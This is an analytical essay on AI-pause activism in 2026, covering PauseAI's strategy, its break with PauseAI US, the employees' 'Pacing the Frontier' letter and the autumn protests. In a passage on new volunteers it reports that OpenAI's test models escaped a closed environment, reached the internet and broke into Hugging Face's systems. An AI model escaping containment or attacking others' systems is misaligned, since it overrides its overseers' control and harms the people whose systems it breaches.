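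PauseAI has since deliberately recruited people through more immediate worries. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe, and six partner organisations joined it in France. Rob Miles warned in 2023 that when a group makes several arguments, its opponents will answer the weakest. Miller accepts some of that risk because he thinks fear of losing a job can be a step towards fear of losing control. When he handed out leaflets in Brixton that autumn, people told him about declining concentration in schools and careless work in offices. Those who mentioned "killing everyone" were mostly young.

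Pull the Plug moved further from PauseAI during the year. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, the group had about 300 members by autumn and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Some of its activists interrupted a hotel dinner for the industry, shouting about the chip maker Nvidia. Fournes called such direct action "extremely counterproductive" and said it would let the companies portray campaigners as criminals. Experiments suggest that PauseAI could also gain by looking moderate in comparison, provided the public can tell the two groups apart, which a joint march makes harder.

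Humans in Control, an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has from the start campaigned on jobs, child safety, data centres and scams alongside the loss of control over AI. It seeks support from both parties. Its volunteers concentrate on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where they can ask candidates what they would do about AI before the candidates have settled views. Its long-term aim is an international agreement not to build AI that nobody can control. In August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director. The group admits that it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and build teams without constant help from staff.

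### PauseAI's argument for a movement

Da Rui and Fournes published PauseAI's fullest case for a mass movement in early summer 2026. They begin with an invented member of the European Parliament who agrees with an expert but does nothing because no voter has asked her to. If she acted alone, she might look foolish to her colleagues. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares her to a fund manager, who can blame the market when everyone loses money but will lose clients if no other fund is losing money. If enough voters spoke up, a politician would no longer be taking that risk alone.

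From there they argue that a pause needs five things:

1. Enough visible public support that leaders gain by signing a treaty.
2. Agreement among influential people that pausing is the responsible choice.
3. Political will in several major powers, so that staying out is unattractive.
4. A technical and legal framework that is ready to use.
5. An organisation able to turn a sudden event into political action.

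PauseAI says it can help with the first, third and fifth conditions, and leaves the other two mainly to experts and policy organisations. By this account, neither researchers nor campaigners can win a pause alone, which makes the two charges at the centre of the dispute look less like alternatives. PauseAI's claim to help with the third condition is the least convincing. Its method relies on politicians' fear of losing votes, but China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia. Da Rui and Fournes hope to build one, and point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk.

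Events soon partly tested the fifth condition. When da Rui and Fournes wrote, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public in July, and they reached 681 in the week when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI organised protests in London, Paris and Berlin that week. It could evidently react quickly, but nobody yet knows how many of the newcomers will still be active in a year.

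Da Rui and Fournes divide the work among four roles borrowed from Bill Moyer, an American activist who wrote about how movements succeed. Moyer thought a movement stalls if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

- The **citizen** understands the problem and treats concern about it as normal. Da Rui and Fournes put researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio here, along with people who explain the science. They add that researchers who leave AI companies over safety send an important signal.
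- The **change agent** organises citizens into a force that politicians notice. PauseAI claims this role.
- The **reformer** briefs officials and drafts policy from within institutions, as ControlAI and MIRI do.
- The **rebel** forces the subject onto the agenda through defiance.

They call the scheme a rule of thumb. It has no obvious place for someone like Buck Shlegeris, who develops safeguards that companies can adopt while they keep building AI. He resembles a reformer, but his work doesn't lead towards a pause.

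PauseAI holds protests but rejects the role of rebel. Da Rui and Fournes say its marches are meant to show how many serious people care, and that a change agent who looked like a rebel would lose credibility and make it harder for everyone else to express concern about AI. They identify the rebels with groups that build on general hostility to AI, and promise to keep PauseAI apart from that hostility. But Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner in February, recruits people who feel it. If PauseAI applied its rule strictly, it would have to give up the kind of alliance that produced its largest march.

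### Money, possible failures and four objections

By its own account, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year, across more than 15 countries. That annual figure is less than half of what PauseAI US spends. PauseAI expected to run out of money in October 2026 and asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand faster and pay for advertising. The British chapter needed about £100,000 a year and had raised roughly £5,000 from individuals soon after asking. Fournes was more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years, but he left open whether it would reduce the risk. Readers also pressed PauseAI to explain its relationship to PauseAI US.

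Da Rui and Fournes list five ways in which the movement could fail. The last column compares their safeguards with events.

| Possible failure | PauseAI's safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People conclude that the West would pause and China would win | Asks only for a binding international treaty; plans chapters in Asia | No organised presence in Asia by summer 2026 |
| The public sees campaigners as enemies of technology | Positive messages; distance from general anti-AI feeling | An event page for the London march used the title "March Against the Machines" |
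| Newcomers change the group's purpose | A charter, and a licence to use the name that headquarters can revoke | Headquarters did not yet control all the chapters' websites and accounts |
| The public links the group with violence | Public break with anyone who advocates it | Reporters found that Moreno-Gama had posted on its Discord server |
| The group takes money from better work | Looks for new donors; would shrink or merge if necessary | Nobody can observe what donors would otherwise have done |

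They also answer four objections. To the objection that a movement cannot grow in time, they reply that they have already built much of one for very little money. This shows they are frugal, but attracting a few hundred marchers is weak evidence that the same methods would work for hundreds of thousands.

Others, such as Anton Leicht, fear that a mass movement will drift towards other causes or become hostile to AI in general. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the charter and the licence to prevent this. These would let them expel a chapter, but they wouldn't stop a politician from using PauseAI supporters' anger about AI to win votes.

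The third objection is that a pause is impossible. They answer that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, and that organised voters would be useful for any serious safety law. They would support a better policy than a pause if one appeared. Leicht doubted that a movement could change its demand so easily, and PauseAI has the demand in its name. Miller considers the name an advantage because it prevents the group from weakening its message.

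The remaining objection is that public opinion has little influence on a decision like this. Da Rui and Fournes answer with their invented legislator, so the whole case depends on whether she is typical. They admit that governments agreed to restrict human cloning without a strong movement behind them, but argue that far more money and power now oppose restricting AI. According to Common Dreams (2026), Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, was expected to spend $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections, more than 300 times what PauseAI had spent in three years.

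### Whether voters' messages move legislators

British campaigners have shown that they can reach politicians. More than 100 MPs and peers support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks the government to introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Several MPs who signed PauseAI UK's letter to Hassabis later spoke in the debate that the group had proposed. PauseAI UK also held a screening in Parliament of Trazzi's film about a failed Californian AI bill. In 2026 it began looking for members of Parliament to propose a way for people to report new kinds of AI cyberattack to the AI Security Institute, and started a campaign for a law on AI companies' liability.

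But most of this was the work of staff and experienced volunteers, who briefed politicians as lobbyists do. ControlAI's list of supporters is some evidence against da Rui and Fournes, since those politicians signed a demand that had no mass movement behind it. Da Rui and Fournes could fairly reply that signing commits a politician to very little. In February PauseAI was still complaining that the government had not produced a new law or even a consultation. Like the invented member of the European Parliament, the politicians may agree but be unwilling to do more, but party discipline or the government's hopes for economic growth may also be holding them back.

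The record elsewhere is similar. PauseAI Germany briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Eight members of the European Parliament came to PauseAI's conference in Brussels, where Brando Benifei, who already worked on AI as one of the EU AI Act's main authors, suggested extending the code of practice that accompanies the Act. PauseAI's accounts of his suggestion differ. Miller says the code could cover AI that companies use internally, while da Rui and Fournes say it could restrict development above certain levels of capability.

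PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, comes closer to applying the pressure the theory requires. Supporters can use it to write to their representatives in under a minute. During its first campaign, around a summit in India, they sent thousands of emails in 14 countries. If the total was 5,000, the average was about 360 per country. If that many had been spread evenly across the 650 members of the British House of Commons, most would have received one email or none. Each chapter chooses its own targets, so some politicians will have received more.

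Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians judge a movement partly by its numbers and partly by its supporters' commitment. A one-minute email adds to the numbers but shows less commitment than a letter or a visit. Miller would like about 20 volunteers in every constituency who could all turn up to meet their member of parliament, which would take 13,000 people. If PauseAI UK's 120 or so dependable supporters doubled every seven months, as its protests roughly have, the group would reach 13,000 in about four years, in 2030.

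The best sign that voters can move legislators on AI is still the US Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws, but fear of extinction had little to do with that vote. Students who protested outside OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 spoke about jobs and clean drinking water. A legislator who listened to them might reasonably respond with a law on jobs or water.

PauseAI could test its claim fairly easily. It could randomly divide politicians with similar records into two groups, ask supporters to write to one group, and see whether those politicians later asked more questions in parliament or supported more amendments on AI than the other group did. Activoice already lets each chapter choose whom its supporters write to.

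## Summer 2026: PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

In late summer 2026 Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, told its supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A recipient copied the email to LessWrong, where readers were arguing about it by about 4 September. Both organisations wanted the same treaty and told their protesters to obey the law. Fournes objected to how the leaders of PauseAI US talked about people who work on AI. Readers took him to mean Holly Elmore.

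### The email and Elmore's response

Fournes wrote that PauseAI endorses pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character. "We do not make humans the problem," he wrote. He thought such attacks conflicted with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. He also argued that a campaign cannot win by vilifying the people it wants to negotiate with, and that a movement that relies on shaming will be neither broad nor lasting. He believed the AI-safety community was starting to change its mind about a pause, and that PauseAI should make it easy for people to do so. He told American supporters that PauseAI looked forward to working with them.

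PauseAI had taken this line for months. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such violence morally wrong and asked members to act in good faith. PauseAI began to distance itself publicly from PauseAI US more recently. Its website had listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, and in 2025 it counted American volunteers' calls to senators among its own achievements. When da Rui and Fournes asked for money in early summer 2026, they said only that PauseAI US was a separate entity with different leaders. A commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* told them that the public does not see the groups as separate, and that whatever one does reflects on both.

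Some people had confused PauseAI with PauseAI US. One person hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Another realised they had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of things the American group had done. But one reader pointed out that the email hardly quoted Elmore, so a newcomer could not tell which of her remarks had gone too far.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion that this was petty infighting. He wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties with PauseAI US" and would probably change the organisation's name to do it. He added that he was not endorsing every reason in the email. Elmore had criticised him in public, so he was not a neutral judge.

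Elmore remained head of PauseAI US. In an interview with Shapira that autumn, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she argued again that AI developers should go to jail. She also complained that Yudkowsky's public behaviour alienated the people her organisation needed to reach. PauseAI had made much the same complaint about her. In an earlier interview with Shapira, she had said that some people would call quarrels between allies "the narcissism of small differences", but that she thought they were in some ways the most real conflicts, because two people who agree about everything else have found the point that divides them.

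### Elmore's reasons for naming people

By the time of that earlier interview, Elmore had moved from San Francisco to Washington. PauseAI US was spending less effort on protests outside AI companies and more on helping voters talk to their representatives. Its daily work had become more conventional, though Elmore, its director, still used harsh language.

A LessWrong reader summarised Elmore's published defence of that language in four claims: that there is an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards a change of mind, and that naming people in public brings in recruits and donations. Elmore wrote on Twitter that "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique" because, in her view, people who work for AI companies or defend them are doing wrong and do not want to hear it. She told Shapira, when discussing Joe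 Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

Her experience with effective altruists had left her suspicious of rules about tone. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she recalled that the forum's moderators had reprimanded her for being upset with users, which she took to mean she could not make her case there if it made people feel bad.

There is some evidence for the third claim. In *The moral critic of the AI industry*, the journalist Mordechai Rorvig wrote that he began to doubt his sympathy for Carlsmith after reading Elmore's verdict. In *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*, Elmore pointed her readers to that passage. But her claim was about the people she confronts, whereas Rorvig was a bystander, and Carlsmith took the job.

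The claim about recruits and money is easier to check, though nobody has published a count. One Effective Altruism Forum user thought her tone attracted people who were tired of the movement's professional manners. Another asked whether her donors had come from the angry posts or the earlier ones arguing for a pause. PauseAI US could find out by asking new donors what they had read. People who stayed away, such as the one who hesitated over PauseAI UK, would be harder to count.

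Liron Shapira, who had organised an early protest with Elmore, partly defended her on LessWrong. He thought she sometimes judged people without giving enough reasons, and had told her so. But he also thought she made it easier for him and others to speak more bluntly by going further than anyone else. A reader asked whether anyone had a convincing written argument for this, and doubted that abrasive condemnation had done much for animal advocacy. The answers were a personal observation that people often do not think something until they hear someone else say it, and an appeal to the radical flank effect. The experiments on that effect did not test insults to named people, so they give Elmore little direct support.

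### Whether a campaign may judge character

People in AI safety had argued about this before, in a 2025 exchange under *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the AI industry. One participant approved of telling a researcher "The work you're doing is evil", which gives the researcher something to stop doing. The participant did not approve of calling the researcher evil, arguing that this escalates the conflict and makes gradual changes of mind harder, but made an exception for Altman.

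PauseAI's rule has no such exception, and several well-known members of the research community disliked it. Richard Ngo had worried in 2023 about activists who insult researchers. Now, as another participant understood him, he thought PauseAI was becoming so conciliatory that it could never admit that some people act maliciously. Critics of the rule argued that it is absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because people have to judge character to know whom to trust. A person's past actions are some of the best evidence of their character. If the head of a company has broken several safety promises, for example, a legislator who is offered another has to consider that person's character.

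A defender of PauseAI replied that nobody denied the link between actions and character, and that the question was which a campaign should talk about. Another participant cited marriage counsellors' observation that couples can often recover from complaints about behaviour but seldom from one partner insisting that the other has a bad character. This participant was undecided about Elmore, and thought boycotts and lawsuits would show determination while putting off fewer people.

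Shapira thought Elmore often reasoned soundly that someone helping to build more powerful AI puts everyone's life at risk, and so is acting wrongly and is a bad person. In the discussion, a reader objected that the last step depends on whether the person knows the work is wrong, but partly withdrew the objection because people can deceive themselves about this, which is also a fault. Carlsmith knew about the danger, since he had described it in the post announcing his move. He could still believe that his own work would reduce it, and an outsider who doubts his sincerity has no direct way to check.

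One man whom Elmore had criticised on Twitter said she had compared him to a defender of slavery in a dispute over a post he described as a joke. Another reader had also taken the post literally and did not blame Elmore for doing so. A third person said the problem was that she had been wrong about him. On this view, PauseAI should ask its members to be accurate, just as it would if they exaggerated the risks from AI, but need not forbid judgements altogether. But claims about a stranger's motives, unlike claims about a broken promise, usually cannot be checked against the record, so a rule of accuracy would also rule out many attacks on character.

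The most workable proposal was to treat organisations and individuals differently. An organisation would report conduct it could verify. For example, it might say that OpenAI's board was given the power to dismiss the chief executive, but he kept his job when the board used it, or that Anthropic made a commitment in its safety policy and later withdrew it. Individuals would remain free to say that they did not trust the people responsible. The participant who suggested this feared that many supporters would otherwise repeat an organisation's verdict on someone's motives as a party line. The proposal would also ease a tension in the principles of PauseAI, which promises in its statement of values not to sugarcoat its message. Members who thought a company's head was dishonest could say so, though not in PauseAI's name.

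Elmore would find this division hard to apply. According to one participant, she regards her personal attacks as representing PauseAI US, on the principle that "the founder is the startup".

PauseAI's appeal to nonviolence is weak if it treats calling someone a sellout as violence, because the insult injures nobody. The stronger argument is that such accusations could lead someone to violence, since a campaign with an open chat server cannot choose who reads its judgements of named people. That risk justifies care with some accusations, such as Guido Reichstadter's against OpenAI's staff, but not a ban on all of them.

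### The argument over "Nuremberg trials"

The sharpest disagreement concerned *Holly's basilisk*, an essay Elmore had published earlier in the year. In it, she imagines AI causing a disaster that humanity survives and that finally persuades governments to stop AI development. She predicts that the public will then want to punish those responsible, perhaps in "the Berkeley trials". Defendants will say they broke no law, and she answers that the leading Nazis whom the Allies tried at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946 said the same. She thinks AI companies have been supplying evidence against themselves for years by warning of the danger while continuing to develop AI, and by asking for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private.

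Elmore expects them to offer what she calls the Anthropic Defense, that "the counterfactual made me do it". A company using this defence says that a rival or China would have built the technology anyway, and less carefully. She thinks this will sound feeble in front of the victims.

The title reverses Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help build it. Elmore had noticed that some people in AI feared being left out of a superintelligent future, but never feared what might happen to them if the world chose a pause. She wanted them to have something to fear from a pause too.

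Elmore's prediction of trials and jail depends on a disaster happening first. A supporter commenting under Elmore's essay expected people to praise the companies' leaders and staff as heroes if a pause came soon, and could live with that, but would demand an international tribunal if disaster came first. That prospect gives a company's leaders a reason to stop early, but it gives ordinary engineers a weaker one, because they cannot bring about a pause and can only resign. It might even encourage staff to hide a serious accident when outsiders most needed to know about it.

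On LessWrong, one critic described her proposal as a call for violence by the state and pointed out that it included safety researchers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, was astonished. He supported such trials himself and saw courts as civilisation's alternative to violence. He argued that, by their own estimates, the companies were risking human extinction, and that most people would think it obvious that someone who builds a doomsday machine should face prosecution. He would accept an acquittal if a court decided that the companies had made the world safer than their rivals would have.

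The user 1a3orn replied that the American constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after the act. Habryka agreed that this should greatly limit any prosecution, but thought existing offences such as reckless endangerment might apply, since they do not require anyone to have been harmed. A prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular company had created a serious risk. That would be difficult when AI researchers' estimates of the probability of a very bad outcome range from almost zero to near certainty.

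Others objected to the word "Nuremberg". One critic took it to mean that the winners set up a special court and execute the losers under new laws. The critic cited Julius Streicher, a newspaper publisher whom the tribunal hanged for crimes against humanity, an offence its charter had only just defined. Habryka answered that the trials were remarkably restrained for their time and that almost everyone was acquitted. In fact, the main tribunal convicted 19 of its 22 defendants and sentenced 12 to death. Habryka said that if he were starting afresh, he would call for prosecution under existing statutes and for new laws against building dangerous AI. That wording states his position much better than the Nuremberg comparison does and avoids most of his critics' objections.

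It does not remove the strategic objection. One participant cited Sun Tzu and the economist Thomas Schelling for the advice to leave an opponent a way out, because people who expect ruin if they lose will fight harder. The advice does not apply where a punishment was fixed in advance, as it was for murdering civilians but not for developing AI. This participant would forgive almost everything the companies had done up to 4 September 2026 and strictly enforce any new laws after that. Habryka thought a fair trial was a reasonable way out, but few people facing prison would see it that way.

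Elmore's critic also worried about losing useful allies. A safety researcher inside an AI company might write a paper that PauseAI could show politicians as evidence for a halt, but he has little reason to help people who promise to put him on trial if they win. PauseAI soon needed such help. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, Fournes urged everyone working in AI safety to "drop everything" and brief journalists and policymakers, who knew they lacked technical knowledge. Some of the people best able to brief them worked for the AI companies.

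### Money and the shared name

Some readers suspected that the email was also meant for funders. One participant had hoped PauseAI would do much better than PauseAI US, but thought less of PauseAI after reading the email and believed the group had become paranoid about upsetting donors and their allies. The participant partly blamed the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. According to the participant, the fund had stopped supporting advocacy altogether. The participant also said that the fund refused to fund anything resembling a call for violence, including even jokes in which a fictional character recommends violence, and had more or less told PauseAI that this was why it could not have a grant.

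This description of the fund's rules comes from one person, not from the fund. Elmore had earlier named the Survival and Flourishing Fund among PauseAI US's donors, so if it does exclude all advocacy, the rule is probably recent or had exceptions. Money was also available elsewhere, and the Future of Life Institute had given PauseAI enough in 2025 to advertise four paid posts.

PauseAI had a reason to care what donors thought, because it expected to run out of money in October. Fournes later reported a donation that should keep it going for two more months, and said it would go back to relying on volunteers if the money ran out. The timing fits the suspicion about funders and the reason Fournes gave equally well. PauseAI had also been asking its members for respectful dialogue since the spring.

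In November, Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that public campaigning was perhaps the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to its urgency, and warned that a shortage of money can make organisations afraid to act. Gates had founded a campaign group and naturally sympathised with the others, but the warning applies to both sides of this dispute. A campaign that depends on a few donors may hold back criticism it thinks is justified, and Elmore, who had given up a research job to campaign, was asking readers she had just criticised to donate.

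Several participants wanted the two organisations to separate completely. One suggested that a funder could offer Elmore support for a new group with a more combative name. In return, she would hand the name PauseAI US to the international organisation and be about ten per cent more careful when criticising people. The two groups could then play good cop and bad cop. This was sensible, because PauseAI could gain from the contrast only if the public could tell the two apart. But Elmore was still running PauseAI US under that name when Shapira interviewed her in the autumn. PauseAI had withdrawn its endorsement, but a voter who saw "PauseAI" on a placard in London and "PauseAI US" in an angry post could not have known that.

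## July to December 2026: laboratory staff and executives call for slower development

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking for a way to slow AI development. More than a thousand of them had signed it by the time PauseAI and PauseAI US fell out over how to talk about people who build AI.

### The employees' letter

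The letter is under 160 words. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Their one request was for the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

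The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later passed 1,300. Many signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei, four other co-founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. In 2025, Anton Leicht had named Encode as the kind of narrowly focused group he preferred to a mass movement.

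OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter in statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, also quotes Sam Altman saying on a podcast that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

Zvi Mowshowitz called the frontier lab employees' open letter the most important in years. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he explained how its wording had attracted so many signatories. The letter asked for preparations to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. It used "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause" or "shutdown", and it did not spell out the danger of extinction. People could therefore sign without believing that it was already time to act. Mowshowitz would have gone somewhat further.

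Some signatories had serious doubts, which the organisers published beside their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter gathered people behind a short demand that hid their disagreements, a practice for which researchers had criticised campaigners for years. Its demand was safer than "Pause AI", however, because developing the tools does not commit anyone to using them.

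### Amodei's essay and the other executives

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported both Altman's and Elon Musk's responses in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

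According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. In July Demis Hassabis had proposed an international body to set standards for new models. Gold reports that Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the proposal.

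The table compares these requests with what the protest groups want.

| Demand | Who must act | What they must do | When development would slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's pause | Governments | Sign a binding treaty that halts frontier AI until it is safe and under democratic control | When the treaty takes effect |
| Stop the AI Race's original demand | The heads of the major AI companies | Publicly commit to pausing frontier development | When every other major company credibly does the same |
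| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | No date or trigger |
| Amodei's September essay | AI companies and governments | Admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress, cooperate globally | Once companies coordinate; evaluators alone slow nothing |

The employees' letter is the furthest from calling for a pause, but it requests tools that a pause would need. Inspectors who could hold every company to a chosen speed could also make them all stop. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who had left the UK's AI Security Institute to write independently, argued in Shapira (2026), *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, for building a "speed dial" instead of a "pause button", although a pause would be one setting on such a dial.

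Holly Elmore and the employees disagree mainly about what companies may do while somebody builds the tools to enforce a halt. Elmore told Shapira that a pause "is really what should precede any next step", because people should not make a problem worse before they have a plan. The employees asked for the tools first. Nobody can enforce an international halt without those tools, so Elmore's order depends on companies stopping voluntarily or on one country stopping its own. The employees' order lets development continue for as long as the preparation takes, and they expected development to get faster.

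OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks that summer because its model Astra was so good at hacking. But Rodriguez says that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe. She also notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. She concludes, as the employees' letter does, that no company wants to slow down first.

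On 29 September, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, published "You can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz disagreed in *AI #189*. If Heck is right, Anthropic has a reason to stay ahead until everyone agrees to slow down, and staying ahead is hard to distinguish from racing.

Amodei later published a second part of his essay. Mowshowitz says in *AI #197* that it set out five things AI legislation should include and listed steps Anthropic had already taken. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with a published measure of how well its basic models predict text. A satirical newsletter, *We Did Warn You* (2026), dates Amodei's second part to 30 November and says that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published an article the same day proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It also cites an October Washington Post report that there was little sign of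 an industry-wide slowdown after the executives' earlier calls.

### What brought in new volunteers

A week before the employees' letter, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

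PauseAI had about 100 sign-ups per week after the Hugging Face attack and 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website that appears to have reposted a British newspaper's article from early October. The original publisher is unclear, and the numbers presumably came from PauseAI, which benefits from looking popular.

They do at least agree with each other. PauseAI had reported about 200 applications a month before the attack, or roughly 46 a week. The article says that sign-ups quadrupled during August and September, a period of about nine weeks. Eight weeks at 100 and one at 681 would give

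(8 × 100) + 681 = 1,481,

against about 415 in nine ordinary weeks. That is 3.6 times as many, close to the fourfold rise in the article.

Nearly half of those volunteers would have signed up in a single week. People apparently signed up much faster after Coxon's warning than after the news that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. But people who heard Coxon already knew about the attack, so the difference doesn't show that the attack mattered less. Elmore told Shapira that concern had been building like heat in water and that Coxon's posts finally brought it to a boil.

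Existing volunteers did much of the work that week. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at Leicester who had put her degree on hold, helped organise an emergency protest. She says in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* that AI could cause extinction within two years and that she cries about it a few times a week.

PauseAI US noticed the change in Congress. About four days after Coxon's posts, its volunteers visited their representatives' offices during an event in Washington. Elmore said staff suddenly wanted details, and some offices asked for examples of legislation. Liron Shapira, a volunteer for the group, joined calls with congressional staff before and after the resignation. In the earlier calls, one reaction was that a treaty was out of the question. A couple of weeks later, staff were asking how much funding the American government's AI safety institute should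 get.

These are campaigners' anecdotes, but they bear on PauseAI's theory that legislators act when voters press them. Voters from the same organisation made the same case before and after the news changed, so the news seems to have made the difference. The visits still mattered because staff who needed help had somebody to ask, which was Elmore's reason for organising before a disaster. But in Shapira's example the staff became interested in funding an institute, which is far less than a pause.

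### Protests from September to November

Turnout in San Francisco did not rise with the sign-ups. Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall in the week after Amodei's essay. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports "dozens" of marchers and dates the march to Thursday 17 September, though another account says Friday. The group's July march had drawn hundreds, but it was held on a Saturday.

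The marchers asked the mayor to declare a local state of emergency over AI and urged staff at both companies to resign and campaign for international limits. Michaël Trazzi said that industry leaders had asked the American government for regulation and that it had rebuffed them. His criticism had partly shifted from the companies to the government.

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable in August. On 20 October it led a walkout to demand a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress could set rules. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies in 50 American cities and on campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally, where the signs were about data centres' water use and the power of technology companies. Within three months, Irreplaceable had organised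 in more places than PauseAI had in three years. It organised mainly around grievances other than extinction, as Leicht had expected a mass movement to do.

In London, Pull the Plug, which had formed the previous winter, used disruptive tactics. In September one of its members climbed on a chair at an AI conference and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were at best "completely incompetent". A clip of her speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post reported on it. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined the group after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and filmed its interruption of an industry dinner. She told Formosa Deportiva that she wanted to show people they were not powerless. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI thought that such tactics would provoke "an immune response" from society.

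That month, vandals in Montreal smashed windows at Mila, the research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and painted "burn the data centers" on a wall. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

Anthropic's shares began trading in New York on 19 November, ten weeks after Amodei's essay, at a valuation of $1.7 trillion. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes two rallies outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that day. Former OpenAI and Anthropic researchers spoke at the first, which opposed recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop more capable AI with little or no human involvement. At noon, members of Stop AI sat down in front of the doors, and police arrested four of them at the building owner's request.

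Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, spoke at the first rally. Elmore had argued in 2025 that people discussed such forecasts instead of acting. Katja Grace, who in 2022 had defended the idea of slowing AI development, told KTVU that giving more power to AI systems was dangerous when nobody could tell what they wanted. At least these two researchers now treated research and protest as compatible. Two days later PauseAI UK held its March Against AI Extinction in London.

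Grace did not think her colleagues had come to share her view. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), posted nine days before the rallies, she described the "sophisticated and worldly position" among people she knew as a fear of regulating AI too much or in slightly the wrong way. She thought the harm from too much regulation was tiny compared with the harm from too little. Others feared that if AI development stopped, it might not restart for a very long time. Grace compared this to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out for fear of never being warm again. She also disagreed with people who saw the public as a "wild and crazy god" that was dangerous to wake. Researchers had raised each of these objections in 2023, and evidently many still held them after the summer's incidents.

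### Whether staff should resign

Coxon's resignation renewed an old argument about working for AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed a policy he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world resign at once and tell the media and governments why.

Alexander wanted to keep another option open, which he called "plan C", in case the world failed to agree on a slowdown. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety would get as far ahead as they could, build the dangerous system before anyone else, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

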